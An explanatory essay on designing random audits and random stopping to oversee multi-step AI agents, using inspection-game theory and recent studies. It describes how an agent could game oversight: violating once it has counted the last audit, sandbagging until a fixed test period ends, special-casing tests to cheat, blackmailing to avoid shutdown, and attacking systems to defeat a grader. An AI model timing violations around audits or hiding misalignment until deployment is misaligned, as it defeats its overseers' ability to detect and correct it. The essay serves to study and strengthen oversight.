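# Random Audits and Random Stopping in Multi-Step AI Oversight

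## What is randomized, and how an agent might respond

When there is too much work to check in full, an overseer can use random auditing, which means checking a sample drawn by chance and relying on the worker not knowing what is in it. Tax offices have long done this. In AI oversight, the worker is usually an agent, meaning a language model that takes a series of actions, such as editing files or running commands, before anyone judges it. A procedure for overseeing such a series of actions is a *multi-step protocol*. An *audit* is a more reliable but resource-intensive check of one step, one output or one whole episode. Overseers hope that a few random audits will keep the agent honest at every step, including the steps nobody reads.

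Suppose a coding agent needs 20 steps to finish a job, and a reviewer has time to read four of them. If the agent knows which four, it can work carefully on those and do whatever it likes on the other 16. This is a simple case of *gaming*, or behaving well only where it expects a check. If the reviewer picks the four at random, and the agent cannot find out which ones before it acts, each step has a 20% chance of being audited. The agent then cannot count on any particular step going unchecked, though most still will.

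Reviewers are short of reading time. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per reviewer roughly doubled, and the remaining human review was increasingly approval without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, but with twice the load, most probably did not.

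### Two things to draw by lot

An overseer can randomize which step to audit, and can also randomize when the episode ends. Ending an episode, a test series or a debate at a moment drawn by chance, which the agent does not know, is *random stopping*. (Game theorists call any choice made by lot a mixed strategy.)

With random audits, the agent does not know whether anyone will check the current step, while with random stopping, it does not know whether another step will follow. Neither method can replace the other. Random stopping only keeps the agent from knowing that a step is the last one. It does not check the agent's work, so an agent stopped at step 13 may have taken 13 bad steps that nobody reviewed. In a simple version, the episode has a 5% chance of ending after every step. It then lasts 20 steps on average, but at each step the agent faces a 95% chance of another.

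A random stop has to happen while the agent is working, but a reviewer can randomly select steps to audit after the agent has finished, as long as the log is intact. The agent then can't discover the selection in advance, because it hasn't been made yet.

### When a violation does not pay

Suppose a violation brings the agent a gain g if no audit finds it, and costs it a sanction S if one does. S might be a fine, a lower training reward or dismissal. With audit probability p, the violation has an expected gain of (1 − p)g and an expected loss of pS. It does not pay when

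pS > (1 − p)g.

An agent that refrains because its expected loss exceeds its gain is *deterred*. In the 20-step example, p is 0.2. If g is 1, deterrence requires 0.2 × S to exceed 0.8, so S must exceed 4. A reviewer who can read only one step in 20 needs a sanction above 19.

The reasoning comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y), where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment in money terms and U converts money into utility. Unlike the condition above, this formula lets the offender keep the income even after a conviction. If utility is simply money and the alternative is worth nothing, f has to exceed Y/p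 to deter the offence, which is 5 in the example. The two versions agree, because a fine of 5 on someone who keeps 1 is a net loss of 4.

The argument appeals to an overseer because the probability of catching an offender, p, can be traded against the fine, f. Catching people is expensive, while fines cost society almost nothing because they only move money around. So if offenders are neutral about risk, the cheapest policy pushes p towards zero and raises f to keep pf constant. For an AI agent, this would mean reading one step in a thousand and making the sanction more than 999 times the gain.

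Becker also recognized that this reasoning fails for offenders who like risk, whom a rare, severe punishment deters less than a frequent, mild one with the same expected penalty. Judges commonly held that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity, but in Becker's model that can be true only of such offenders. Whether a given AI system acts as if it likes risk is an empirical question.

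*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to two language models, a solver that answers and an auditor that decides whether to check. The solver's "deterrence margin" is p(r_A − r_M) − Ω, where p is the probability of an audit, r_A is the reward when an audit finds a good answer or there is no audit, r_M is the reward when an audit finds a bad answer, and Ω is the solver's extra gain from misbehaving. The solver does better by behaving well when the margin is positive. As in Becker, the solver keeps Ω even when it is caught, so if p is 0.2 and Ω is 1, the gap between the two rewards has to exceed 5.

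Whether an audit deters cheating depends partly on what the agent could have earned honestly. In many AI settings the only penalty for a bad result is that it gets no credit, which makes S zero. That can be enough if honest work would have earned the same gain, since a certain 1 is better than an 80% chance of 1. If the agent cannot do the task honestly, it gets nothing by refraining, so cheating has the higher expected payoff unless an audit is certain. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, prove a version of this: if an agent gets no credit for giving up and loses only the task's reward when caught, it can never do worse by trying a forbidden route, as long as the attempt itself does not lower its payoff. Their remedies include giving credit for stopping and setting sanctions larger than the forfeited reward. A developer can set such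 sanctions more easily than a court can, because the developer writes the agent's training objective and the sanction is not limited by what an offender can pay. With large enough sanctions, rare audits deter every type of agent, provided that the evidence survives any attempt at concealment and the agent cannot find out beforehand whether it will be audited.

The condition also takes p as given. An overseer who has found nothing for months may well stop auditing, so deterrence requires *commitment*: the overseer must fix an audit rule in advance and keep to it even when another audit no longer seems worthwhile.

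### One bad step or many

Catching violations is a separate matter from deterring them, and random audits of 20% of steps often miss violations. If exactly one of the 20 steps is bad, four random audits find it 20% of the time. If three are bad, the probability that all four audits land on the 17 clean steps is 17/20 × 16/19 × 15/18 × 14/17, or about 49%, so the reviewer catches at least one bad step about 51% of the time.

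The table extends this to other numbers of bad steps. Its last column gives the sanction S needed for deterrence. It assumes that each bad step adds 1 to the agent's gain, and that if any bad step is discovered, the agent loses its whole gain and incurs S once.

| Bad steps out of 20 | Chance that four random audits find at least one | Sanction must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 37% | 3.4 |
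| 3 | 51% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 72% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 96% | 0.5 |

Random checks therefore work well against repeated violations but often miss a single decisive one. Reading more steps helps only gradually. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad step, the reviewer must read 19 of the 20 steps if only one is bad, or 12 if three are. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume the reviewer recognizes every bad step they read.

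Many harmful acts, such as deleting a database, take only one step. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents up to 30 turns on programming tasks whose visible tests no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, every time by special-casing, which means writing code to return the answer the faulty test required. Across the three models in the study, the median cheat was added at the fourth turn, and 16 of 55 were already in the first version of the code, before the agent had run a test. A reviewer sampling steps would not have had a long series of violations to find. If an agent cheats once in every job, the reviewer has more chances to catch it, and after ten jobs there is an 89% chance of having done so at least once. Random audits are weakest against a violation that has to succeed only once. The gain g from such a violation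 may also be far larger than 1, and the sanction S has to grow in proportion, so if g is 100, S must exceed 400.

### The trouble with a known last step

Random stopping addresses a different worry, which comes from *backward induction*, or reasoning from a known last step to earlier ones. The usual example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Repetition gives them a reason to cooperate, since a player can punish defection in later rounds. But if both know that the game lasts exactly 20 rounds, both defect in round 20 because no later round remains. Since they will defect in round 20 whatever happens in round 19, they have no reason to cooperate in round 19 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's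 *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry states that defection throughout is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that remain best replies to each other from every point the game could reach.

If one player is instead an overseer whose only sanction is to stop giving the agent work, the threat has no force at step 20, when no work remains to withhold. An overseer who realizes this will not trust the agent with step 20, however well step 19 went. Good conduct at step 19 then brings the agent no benefit, and the same reasoning removes trust at each earlier step. A sanction that arrives after the episode avoids this problem. With p at 0.2 and S above 4, a violation gains the agent no more at step 20 than at step 1. A known ending therefore mainly weakens oversight that relies on offering or withholding future work, and hiding the ending can help in those cases.

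The harm a fixed ending does in practice is less certain than the proof suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people in long games of fixed length behave much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. The proof assumes that each player is sure the other is rational, sure that the other is sure, and so on, and that both go on believing this after a long run of cooperation that a rational player would never have begun. If one player thinks there is even a small chance that the other simply copies its opponent's last move, both can rationally cooperate until near the end. For an overseer, a fixed ending is therefore more likely to lead to a bad final stretch than to the extreme case of total collapse.

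### Reasoned and trained responses

The discussion so far assumes that the agent weighs a risk. An AI system can do this, but its training can also lead it to respond to audits without weighing any risk.

Most leading language models go through *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a person, a program or a second model gives each attempt a numerical score, the *reward*. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle often repeats thousands of times. The model does not collect the reward and need not know that it exists. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for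 collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

In a *reasoned response*, the model itself is unchanged and acts on information about audits that it can see, typically in its instructions. *Agentic Misalignment Deterrence* tested this by placing three language models in a scenario where earlier models had blackmailed a decision-maker to avoid being shut down, and stating an audit probability between 0 and 0.95 in the instructions. As the stated probability rose, harmful behaviour fell by 18 to 49 percentage points and the models discussed the probability more in their written reasoning, which looks a good deal like deterrence.

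The results from Ghosh's coding agents are harder to interpret. Sonnet cheated on 22 of 60 tasks originally, and on 8 with one added sentence saying that an AI reviewer would read the whole session. But it cheated on only 1 when it was instead instructed not to special-case tests, with no mention of a reviewer. The notice may have worked partly because the model inferred from it what its users wanted, but nobody can check this because the record did not include the model's reasoning.

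A *trained response* happens when audits alter the rewards and training on those rewards alters the model. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained small models against a scoring model that was inexpensive to run but rewarded some things of no real value. With probability p, an audit replaced its score with a more trusted one and subtracted a fine if the two differed too much. Here the deterrence condition applies to average rewards. If violations receive less reward on average than honest attempts, training makes them rarer, even if the model has never encountered p. Agarwal and colleagues likewise call a behaviour "incentivized" when the training signal makes it more probable, whether or not the model reasons about rewards.

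This is *correction*, which is easy to mistake for deterrence because both reduce violations. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) gives a clear example. During training, a *weak verifier*, which uses few resources but can be fooled by models, scores every response. A *strong verifier*, which is more reliable but uses more resources, then audits a share of the responses that passed. When it finds a *hack*, a response that passes the weak verifier but fails the strong one, the training procedure replaces that response's reward. This works even if the model isn't told about the audits.

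Evidence about how a model responds to a warning is therefore poor evidence about how it responds to training, and vice versa. A warning in the instructions can work immediately, even on violations the model has never tried, but only if the model reads and believes it. Training doesn't depend on belief, but it can penalize only violations that the model commits during training and that are audited, so rare audits provide little training signal. Wang and colleagues used 512 responses in each training step, so a 2% audit rate covers about ten of them and a 20% rate about a hundred. In Becker's model, the two rates deter a risk-neutral offender equally if the expected fine is the same, but in these training runs, frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones.

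The two responses can also occur together, because training can produce a model that thinks about audits. OpenAI found that o3 and its newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or overseen as some of their reinforcement learning progressed. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports a related result from July 2026, that reinforcement learning of the kind developers use on production models increases reward-seeking, the tendency to do whatever the model believes its grader rewards. Such a model may respond to audits that no one has announced, or that do not exist. Gans and Holden describe agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests that same month, many of which had already obtained the answers by unauthorized means. These agents wrongly expected the grader to check how they had got the answers, and they kept attacking other systems to find a way to defeat that check.

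## Theory of random inspection: how often and when to check

The *inspection game*, a model from game theory, addresses whether an overseer would choose to keep up the audits that deterrence requires. An inspector decides whether to inspect and an inspectee decides whether to comply, and neither sees the other's choice first. The early work, in the 1960s, dealt with arms control agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) lists later applications to tax inspection, environmental protection and quality control in supply chains.

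### Why neither side can be predictable

Suppose an agent gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 if an audit finds it. The overseer loses 1 whenever it audits and 10 from any violation it doesn't audit. An audit comes in time to undo the damage.

| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent complies | Agent 0, overseer −1 | Agent 0, overseer 0 |
| Agent violates | Agent −4, overseer −1 | Agent +1, overseer −10 |

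If the overseer always audits, the agent complies, and the audits waste money. If the overseer then stops auditing, the agent starts violating, which makes audits worthwhile again. Whatever fixed choices the two make, one of them could do better by changing. The only stable outcome, or *equilibrium*, is for both to choose at random, with probabilities such that neither can gain by switching.

The audit probability p has to make the agent indifferent. With g for the gain and S for the sanction, as before, the two sides of the deterrence condition must then be equal, which happens when

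p = g/(g + S),

which is 20% here, the threshold below which a violation pays.

The overseer's payoffs determine the violation rate. If an audit costs k and catching a violation is worth r, audits break even when the agent violates a fraction k/r of the time. With k = 1 and r = 10, the agent violates 10% of the time. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives the same ratio and concludes more generally that each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs.

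These figures assume that the reviewer recognizes every violation in the steps they audit. Kolokoltsov and colleagues allow for an inspector who misses some, and the required audit rate is then g/(g + S) divided by the probability that the inspector recognizes a violation. A reviewer who recognizes half of the violations they read has to audit 40% of the steps instead of 20%. One who recognizes fewer than a fifth can't deter this agent even by reading every step.

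The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also study a large population whose members copy whatever has worked better for others. Violation spreads below the same threshold, because violators do better than compliers there, and dies out above it, where they do worse. Reinforcement learning is closer to this process than to calculating the odds.

### Why a harsher sanction may change nothing

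Raising the sanction from 4 to 9 lowers the agent's threshold from 20% to 10%. In equilibrium, the overseer's audit rate also falls to 10%, and the violation rate stays the same despite the higher sanction, because neither k nor r has changed. Tsebelis (1990) concluded in *Penalty Has No Impact on Crime* that, under a wide variety of conditions, more severe penalties do not change criminal behaviour at equilibrium.

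This result differs from Becker's account, in which a higher fine deters violations, because Becker's policy-maker sets the probability of conviction, whereas this overseer reacts to the agent's behavior. A harsher sanction makes violations rarer at first. Audits then find fewer violations, so the overseer audits less, and the agent violates more until audits are worthwhile again. In the end, the harsher sanction leads to less auditing but the same rate of violations.

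A real objection to the paradox is that the two sides' payoffs may be linked. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016), a working paper on tax evasion, calls Tsebelis's result misleading for this reason. In the version by Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the inspector collects the fine, so a higher fine makes each catch more valuable. If inspections always detect violations, the violation rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the criminal profit plus the fine. If the inspection costs 1 and the profit is 1, raising the fine from 4 to 9 cuts violations from 20% to 10%.

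A tax office may well benefit from such a link, but a developer mostly would not, because lowering a model's training reward brings in no money to pay reviewers. So the paradox, if anything, describes AI oversight better than it describes taxation, at least where the overseer decides from week to week whether auditing is still worth the effort.

### What commitment changes

Suppose instead that the overseer announces an audit rate slightly above g/(g + S) and sticks to it. The agent now does best by complying every time. The table compares this with the equilibrium, using the same costs as before.

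| Sanction S | Audit rate | Violations without commitment | Overseer's expected cost without commitment | Overseer's expected cost with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 19 | 5% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The audit rates are nearly the same in both cases. With commitment there are no violations, and the overseer's only loss comes from auditing. A higher sanction now helps too, because the overseer can audit less without losing deterrence.

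Game theorists call this *inspector leadership* because the inspector moves first by fixing a rule. The idea goes back to Michael Maschler's work in the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes an inspector who makes the decision using a roulette wheel or some other device with verifiable odds. An overseer of many agents can instead promise to inspect a fixed fraction of them in every period, which outsiders can check more easily than the odds of a single draw.

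Commitment also doesn't help if the overseer would rather catch a violation than see none. The simplest example in Kolokoltsov and colleagues shows this. The inspectee gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 1 if caught, so inspecting more than two-thirds of the time deters violations. The inspector gets +1 for a catch, −2 for a miss and −1 for inspecting when there is no violation. At a rate just above two-thirds, the inspectee never violates and the inspector loses about 0.67 a round. At a rate just below it, the inspectee always violates and the inspector roughly breaks even. An inspector who could commit would therefore choose the lower rate and allow the violations. Rewarding an auditor per catch, whether the auditor is a person or a model, risks creating the same incentive.

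### An agent that counts the audits

The analysis so far covers a single decision. In a multi-step protocol, the overseer might have a fixed number of audits to spread over a longer series of steps, and the agent may notice each audit as it happens. Melvin Dresher first analysed this game, and von Stengel generalized it. The inspectee can count the inspections. The game ends if the inspector catches a violation, and the inspector learns nothing about uninspected steps.

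Take two periods and one inspection. The inspector gets +1 for a catch, −1 for a missed violation and 0 if there is no violation, and the inspectee gets the opposite. The inspectee intends at most one violation. It is easiest to begin with the second period:

- If the inspector has already used the inspection, the inspectee violates safely, and the inspector gets −1.
- If the inspection is still available, the inspector uses it, the inspectee complies, and the inspector gets 0.

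Suppose the inspector inspects in the first period with probability p. If the inspectee complies at first, the inspector gets −1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of −p. If the inspectee violates at once, the inspector's expected payoff is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The inspector's best choice of p makes the two payoffs equal, so −p = 2p − 1 and p = 1/3. The value of the game to the inspector is −1/3.

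Choosing the period by coin toss would be worse. With p = 1/2, the inspectee complies in the first period and waits. Half the time, it sees the inspector use the only inspection and can then violate without risk, so the inspector's expected payoff falls to −1/2. Holding the inspection back is valuable because it deters violations only until it is used.

The same thing happens in the 20-step job with four audits, and the effect is large. Suppose the sanction is again 4 times the gain, the overseer picks four of the 20 steps at random, and the agent can see each audit. The agent can then comply until the fourth audit and violate afterward. This fails only if the fourth audit falls on the last step, which happens 20% of the time. In the other 80% of episodes, the agent can violate with no risk of being audited. Even a sanction of 400 times the gain would not help, because this agent never violates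 while an audit is still possible.

von Stengel gives the inspector's best schedule. Let n be the number of steps left, m the number of inspections left, and b the penalty as a multiple of the gain. Define s(n, m) as the sum of C(n, i) × b^(m − i) for i from 0 to m, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The inspector should inspect the next step with probability

s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m).

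In the two-period game, b is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3. For 20 steps, four audits and a penalty of 4, it gives about 14% at the first step, below 20%, so the overseer saves more audits for later. If the overseer commits to this schedule, the agent complies as long as any audits remain, and they run out before the last step in about 28% of episodes, down from 80%. Raising the penalty lowers that figure further, but no finite penalty brings it to zero when there are fewer audits than steps.

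When b is 0, meaning a caught violator is stopped but not penalized further, the formula reduces to m/n and the inspector's best strategy is to pick four steps uniformly at random. Even then, the agent gets away with a violation in 80% of episodes.

Two features of this solution matter for long AI tasks. First, the schedule does not depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or has already got away with, so the overseer can follow it without knowing what happened in the unread steps. Second, the violations can differ in value. Von Stengel's example is a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the last theft, which completes a bomb, is worth the most. Both features require the penalty for each violation to be proportional to what that violation would have gained. Von Stengel proves that under any other penalty, the schedule depends on the inspectee's plans.

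Commitment also helps here. In the two-period game, suppose the inspector's payoff from a caught violation is −0.5 instead of 1, because even a caught violation is a failure of the regime. Without commitment, the inspector's expected loss is 2/3. If the inspector commits to the same one-in-three chance of inspecting in the first period, the expected loss falls to 1/3, because the inspectee no longer violates in that period.

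Reviewers can avoid the counting problem by choosing which steps to audit only after the agent has finished. If they must audit during the work, they can select each step independently with a 20% chance, so the agent cannot use past audits to predict future ones. This makes the workload uncertain, since about 9% of 20-step jobs would need seven or more audits.

### Random or predictable timing

*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) shows when surprise inspections are better than announced ones. The obvious argument for surprise is that an inspectee who knows the date can tidy up just before it. In the paper's model, a firm's effort slowly changes the quality of its product, and an inspection reveals the current quality to the public. The firm profits from its reputation, so effort today benefits it only if quality is still good at the next inspection.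 The incentive is therefore weaker when that inspection is further away.

The exact condition is that the average of e^(−(r + λ)T) must never fall below q. Here T is the time to the next inspection, r is the firm's discount rate, λ is the speed at which quality changes, and q rises with the cost of effort. With fixed dates, the condition is hardest to meet right after an inspection, when the next one is a full interval away. The regulator has to make the interval short enough to meet the condition then, which gives the firm more incentive than it needs the rest of the time. If inspections arrive at random with a constant chance per day, the incentive is the same every day, so the regulator never has to provide more than the firm needs.

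If time is measured in years, r + λ is 1 and q is 0.5, fixed inspections must come at least every 0.69 years, or about every eight months. Random inspections meet the condition with an average gap of one year, so about 30% fewer are needed. Varas and colleagues prove that a constant random rate is the cheapest policy when the regulator cares only about incentives.

When the regulator mainly wants information, they conclude instead that inspections should happen on planned dates. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the quality, so a second look would reveal little, and a random schedule will sometimes waste an inspection this way. When both aims matter, the best policy can combine planned and random inspections. After an inspection, the regulator waits for a fixed period, inspects with some probability on the day it ends, and from then on inspects at random at a constant rate. A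 regulator with many firms can do this with two lists, one of recently inspected firms, which it leaves alone, and one of the rest, which it samples at random.

In this model, cheap inspections favour fixed dates if information has some value, because the regulator's inspections to gather information are then frequent enough to give the firm sufficient incentive. Costly effort by the firm favours random checks. A regulator who is much more impatient than the firm prefers fixed dates even if only incentives matter, because it gains more from postponing the cost of inspection than from spreading the incentive evenly.

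All of this assumes that an inspection reveals only the present state, so a firm can recover from past neglect before anyone looks. Many AI agents leave a log, and an audit of the log may reveal everything the agent has done since the last audit, which makes the case for surprise much weaker. If the next audit is sure to reveal any bad action, and the overseer will then end the project, the agent gains nothing by tidying up beforehand. Deterrence then depends on how soon the audit comes on average, allowing for discounting, and a fixed date can deter the agent as well as a random one.

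Neither regular nor random audits have an advantage unless the agent's conduct affects how long the project lasts. If an agent is searching for a new drug, the project ends when it succeeds. An honest agent will probably finish early, so the overseer often never has to pay for an audit scheduled far ahead, while a shirking agent delays success and will still be there when the audit comes. Regular audits work best in this case because a distant, fixed date deters shirking at little cost to the overseer. If an agent is instead keeping a power station running, the project ends when the station fails. A neglectful agent may cause a failure before a distant audit arrives, so that audit hardly deters it. To deter neglect, there must at every moment be some chance of an audit very soon, and random audits provide this at the lowest cost.

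If neglect only sometimes leaves evidence, two audits in quick succession will usually give the same result, so it is better to space them out. Regular audits are therefore best even for some maintenance work. Where random audits are still best, the schedule includes a period without audits after each one.

Announcing the checks can also be right when there are too few of them. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares school examinations to the policing of speeding drivers, and argues for concentrating incentives on those who find the desired action hard. For students who find learning hard, this means announcing exactly what the test will cover. Concentration helps because audits deter violations only above a threshold probability, which is 50% if the sanction equals the gain from a violation. Four audits spread over 20 steps give each step a 20% chance of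 being audited, so the agent can profitably violate at all of them. If the overseer announces that the four audits will fall among seven named steps, each of those steps has a 57% chance, and the agent complies there.

Seven honest steps are better than none, but the overseer has openly accepted gaming on the other 13. This makes sense if the agent can do little harm outside the seven steps, for example because only those steps touch a live database, but not if it can do the same damage at any step.

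Predictable checks again work best in *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021). The inspectee stays compliant until a lapse at some random time, and can voluntarily report that lapse. The principal achieves the highest possible compliance by inspecting in regular cycles. Because these inspections serve to keep the reports honest, the principal suspends them while the inspectee admits to being non-compliant.

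### Many agents and one audit budget

An overseer of AI systems often has thousands of agents or outputs to watch. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, model this with an authority that pays people according to what they report about themselves, as a benefits office does. Each person has a true type, such as a level of assets, and may report a different one. The authority commits in advance to an audit probability for each possible report and fines anyone an audit catches misreporting.

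Once the authority has announced its rule, there may be several equilibria among the agents. Das and colleagues assume that the agents settle on the one that is worst for the authority, which is a sensible assumption for safety. In von Stengel's leadership game, by contrast, the inspectee complies when it is exactly indifferent, on the argument that the inspector could otherwise raise the audit rate slightly.

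Their two-type example shows how much a small change in the audit rate can matter. Half of the people are low types, who earn 1 by reporting honestly, and half are high types, who earn 2. Falsely claiming to be a high type costs 4 if an audit exposes the lie. A low type who lies therefore expects 2 − 4p at audit rate p, which is more than the honest 1 whenever p is below 25%. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and the authority's payoff per person is close to 1.875. At exactly 25%, low types do equally well by lying or being honest, and in the worst case they all lie, which reduces the authority's payoff to 0.25. No audit rate is optimal, because any rate above 25% could be slightly lower and still keep everyone honest, while 25% itself allows the worst case. With more types, people lie if their honest payment is below the best expected return from lying and tell the truth if it is above.

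A fixed number of audits is riskier than a fixed rate. Suppose there are 1,000 people in this example and the authority can carry out 200 audits. If everyone is honest, only 500 claim to be high types, and the authority can audit 40% of them, which is enough to deter lying. If all 1,000 claim to be high types, the same 200 audits cover only 20%, which is too few. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria. Das and colleagues prove that with 250 audits or fewer, universal lying remains an equilibrium under any audit rule the authority can use within its budget. A review team with fixed hours faces the same problem when many copies of a model start to cut corners together.

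An authority could adjust its audit rates as reports come in, for example by threatening to audit everybody if suspiciously many people claim to be high types. Das and colleagues call such a policy *adaptive*. They prove that it can't guarantee the authority more than audit rates fixed in advance can, apart from an arbitrarily small margin, provided that the fine rises no faster than the payment in proportional terms. This condition holds in the example, where the payment doubles from 1 to 2 while the fine for a false report rises only from 3 to 4. It also holds for any fine that consists of a fixed charge plus a multiple of the payment. If the fine rises proportionally faster than the payment, the proof no longer applies, and adjusting might help.

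The result is narrower than the word "adaptive" suggests, because even the fixed rule can audit some reports more heavily than others. The theorem therefore does not support auditing everything at the same rate. It also assumes so many agents that no single one affects the overall pattern of reports. That assumption fails when one model produces most of the work under review.

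## Theory of an uncertain ending

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last round undoes cooperation by backward induction. If every round instead has the same chance of being followed by another, no round is certain to be the last, so backward induction has no starting point.

### How likely another round must be

The players also need enough of a future to protect. Suppose each gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Let δ be the chance that another round follows. One player uses the "grim" strategy, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. The other player can respond in two ways:

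- Cooperating throughout earns 3 per round. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so the expected total is 3/(1 − δ).
- Defecting at once earns 5 now and 1 in each later round, so the expected total is 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use grim to derive this threshold because no other strategy punishes defection more harshly. They also give a stricter threshold for a player who is unsure what the partner will do. If the partner is equally likely to play grim or to always defect, cooperating is better only when δ is at least 0.6. Even above both thresholds, people in experiments often defect.

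An overseer who can dismiss an agent is in a similar position. If each step has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another, the agent can expect nine more steps after the current one. Suppose each honest step is worth 1 to the agent and a detected violation leads to dismissal. If the overseer detects every violation, the agent benefits only from violations that gain it more than 9. If random audits detect only 20% of violations, this threshold drops to 1.8, so the overseer still needs audits even if the agent doesn't know when the task will end.

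Random stopping also wastes work. With a 0.9 chance of continuing after each step, the agent reaches step 20 only about 13.5% of the time (0.9^19), so it would seldom finish a 20-step job. To finish half the time, it needs a continuation chance of about 0.965 per step for a 20-step job and about 0.9965 for a 200-step job.

Raising δ that far only strengthens the incentive, but the job itself still has an end. An agent that knows the job takes 20 steps knows that step 20 is the last, whatever the lottery does before then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that backward induction applies again if both players know an upper bound on the length of the game, and a cap on the number of steps is such a bound. Even without a bound, defection can in principle spread backward from the point where the chance of continuing becomes, and stays, too low. According to the entry, it is doubtful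 that real players could calculate that point, let alone count on each other to do so.

An overseer can avoid wasting half-done work by letting the agent finish each job and randomly deciding only whether it gets another. The agent then doesn't know which job will be its last. This works as long as the agent values the next job enough.

### Tests that might be real

Random stopping can also apply to a series of tests. If an agent knows how long testing will last, it only has to behave until testing ends. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) models this with an evaluation period of fixed length. An agent that keeps its scores for dangerous behaviour below a threshold is free to act without supervision after the period ends.

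Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study an AI agent that cannot tell whether testing is over. The agent may be *aligned*, meaning that it wants what its overseer wants, or *misaligned*, and the overseer does not know which. The agent first faces some number of tests, and the overseer then decides whether to deploy it, which here means giving it one real task. Every test looks exactly like the real task, and both give the agent a choice between a good action and a bad one. Only the real task affects anyone's payoff.

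| Outcome | Overseer | Aligned agent | Misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed, takes the good action | G | G | −1 |
| Deployed, takes the bad action | −1 | −1 | R |
| Not deployed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

G is the benefit of a job done well, relative to the harm of one done badly. R is what a misaligned agent gains by misbehaving, relative to its cost of behaving well. The overseer cannot punish the agent or limit what it does once deployed. As a worst case, Chen and colleagues assume that the misaligned agent would rather not be deployed than be deployed and behave well.

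This allows two aims. The first is *screening*, in which the tests lead misaligned agents to reveal themselves so that the overseer can reject them. The second is what Chen and colleagues call "disciplining", in which a misaligned agent reaches deployment but behaves well there at least some of the time.

If R = 3 and G = 1, the overseer gains from deploying a misaligned agent that behaves well more than 1/(G + 1), or 50%, of the time. The agent gains from deployment if it behaves well less than R/(R + 1), or 75%, of the time. Between 50% and 75%, both gain, so disciplining can beat screening. Such a range exists only when R is greater than 1/G. If G were 0.2, the overseer would need good behaviour 83% of the time, which is above the agent's 75% limit, so the overseer would do best to reject it.

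### Two ways to draw the number of tests

Suppose the agent remembers everything and can count the tests it has taken. The overseer commits to choosing the number of tests at random and deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all of them. According to Proposition 4 of the paper, with enough tests available, the overseer can get as close as they like to the best possible result, whether that means screening or disciplining. Which of the two happens depends on the probability distribution used to choose the number of tests.

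Start with a uniform draw, in which any number of tests from 0 to 9 is equally likely. The real task is then equally likely to be any of ten episodes. A misaligned agent has to choose when to misbehave for the first time:

- If it misbehaves in episode 1, it has a 10% chance of being in deployment and gaining 3. Otherwise it fails a test and gets 0. Its expected payoff is 0.3.
- If it waits until episode 2, it still has a 10% chance of gaining 3, but also a 10% chance that episode 1 was the real task, in which case it has behaved well for a payoff of −1. Its expected payoff is 0.2.
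- Every further episode of waiting costs another 0.1. If it waits until episode 10, it expects −0.6.

The agent therefore misbehaves at once. The overseer rejects it 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the draw is zero tests and the agent does its damage. The uncertainty makes the agent reveal itself early, which helps in choosing between agents but doesn't get honest work out of this one at any step. A larger R does not change the result, because waiting never improves the agent's chance of misbehaving in the real task.

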